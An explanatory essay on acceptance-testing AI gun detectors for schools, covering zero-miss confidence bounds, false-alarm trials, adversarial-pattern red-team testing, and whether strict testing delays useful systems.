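Suppose a buyer wants to be 95% confident that a gun detector misses fewer than 1% of visible guns. Staff carry a replica past the camera *n* times outside school hours, and the system raises an alarm every time. If the true miss rate is *p* and the passes are independent, the chance of this perfect result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest miss rate still compatible with it, at 95% confidence, is the one for which

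(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

If a system passes all *n* tests, the 95% upper confidence bound on its true miss rate is *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *p* is small. With 30 passes and no misses, the true miss rate could still be almost 10%. Showing that it is below 1% takes 299 passes with no misses.

That result holds only for the conditions in the test. If the buyer wants the same assurance by day and at night, at two distances, and with the gun fully visible and partly covered, the test must cover eight combinations. At 299 passes each, that is 2,392 passes, which take about 40 hours at one pass a minute.

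The passes also have to be reasonably independent. A hundred frames from one walk past the camera count as one pass. Three hundred walks by one person with one replica on one afternoon are weaker evidence than the formula implies, so the testers should vary the people, clothing and replicas.

A rule that allows no misses will often reject a good detector by chance. Allowing one or two misses makes this less likely but requires more passes:

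| Misses allowed | Passes needed | Chance of passing if true miss rate is 0.5% | Chance of passing if true miss rate is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 39% | 97% |

The buyer has to choose the row before the test starts, because a supplier that could keep adding passes until the result looked good would meet the requirement too often.

False alarms need a separate test on ordinary activity. By the same arithmetic, showing that a camera raises fewer than one false alarm per 100 days takes about 300 camera-days without a false alarm, such as ten cameras running for a month. The buyer should run both tests at the same confidence threshold, because a supplier could otherwise lower it to detect more of the replica guns and raise it to avoid false alarms on the ordinary footage.

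### Testing with an attacker

A detector could pass all 2,392 of these trials and still miss nearly everyone who wears a pattern designed to fool it. The trials estimate how often the detector fails in conditions like those tested. An attacker searches for rare conditions that make it fail, and more trials are unlikely to include one by chance, because the effects of random changes to a picture mostly cancel out, while those of designed changes add up.

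Adding a known adversarial shirt to the test helps only a little. If the detector finds the person wearing the shirt in 299 passes out of 299, the buyer learns that this shirt rarely works on this detector. A new pattern computed for the detector could still succeed, as such patterns did against some of the models that Liang and colleagues tested.

In a better test, a skilled team gets the product, a description of its defences and a fixed period, perhaps four weeks, to design an adaptive attack. The team may try dozens of patterns, and the best result will be partly luck, so the team should then film the best pattern on new passes. If the pattern hides its wearer in 12 of 60 passes, the attack success rate is 20%, and the true rate for that pattern is probably between 11% and 32%.

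Even this result may understate the risk, because another team might find a better pattern. If the first team finds no pattern that works, the buyer knows only that four weeks of skilled effort were not enough. Certified defences can guarantee that no patch of a stated size will work, but only for some objects and under stated assumptions. Trials alone can't prove that no pattern will work, but a contract can reasonably require the system to resist a named team with stated access and time.

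### Whether strict tests delay useful systems

Demanding more proof may keep useful products from people who need them. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the AI Act overregulates and requires too much of high-risk systems, and that the postponement only delays the problem. Her criticism is of the Act in general, but it is partly persuasive for cameras. A school with no detector misses every gun that its staff don't see, so even a mediocre detector might help.

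Delay can also matter more across a district than at a single school. If a visible gun passes a camera at each school once in ten years, a three-month delay creates a 2.5% chance of missing an opportunity to detect one at any one school. A district of 165 schools would miss about four opportunities.

This is a weak argument against the ordinary acceptance test, which would take a week or two and cost little compared with a contract worth millions. Without the test, a district may pay for software that rarely works at its own entrances and rely on it instead of staff. A poor detector can also be worse than none because of its false alarms, especially if armed police respond.

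The argument against requiring a long adversarial test for every product and every update is stronger. Resistance to patterns designed to fool the model would add little safety at a school, where someone can hide a gun in a bag, and four weeks of expert work might be better spent on camera placement. The extra test is easier to justify at a fenced site monitored only by software at night. A buyer could repeat the short test after each update and the adversarial test only after a major change to the model.
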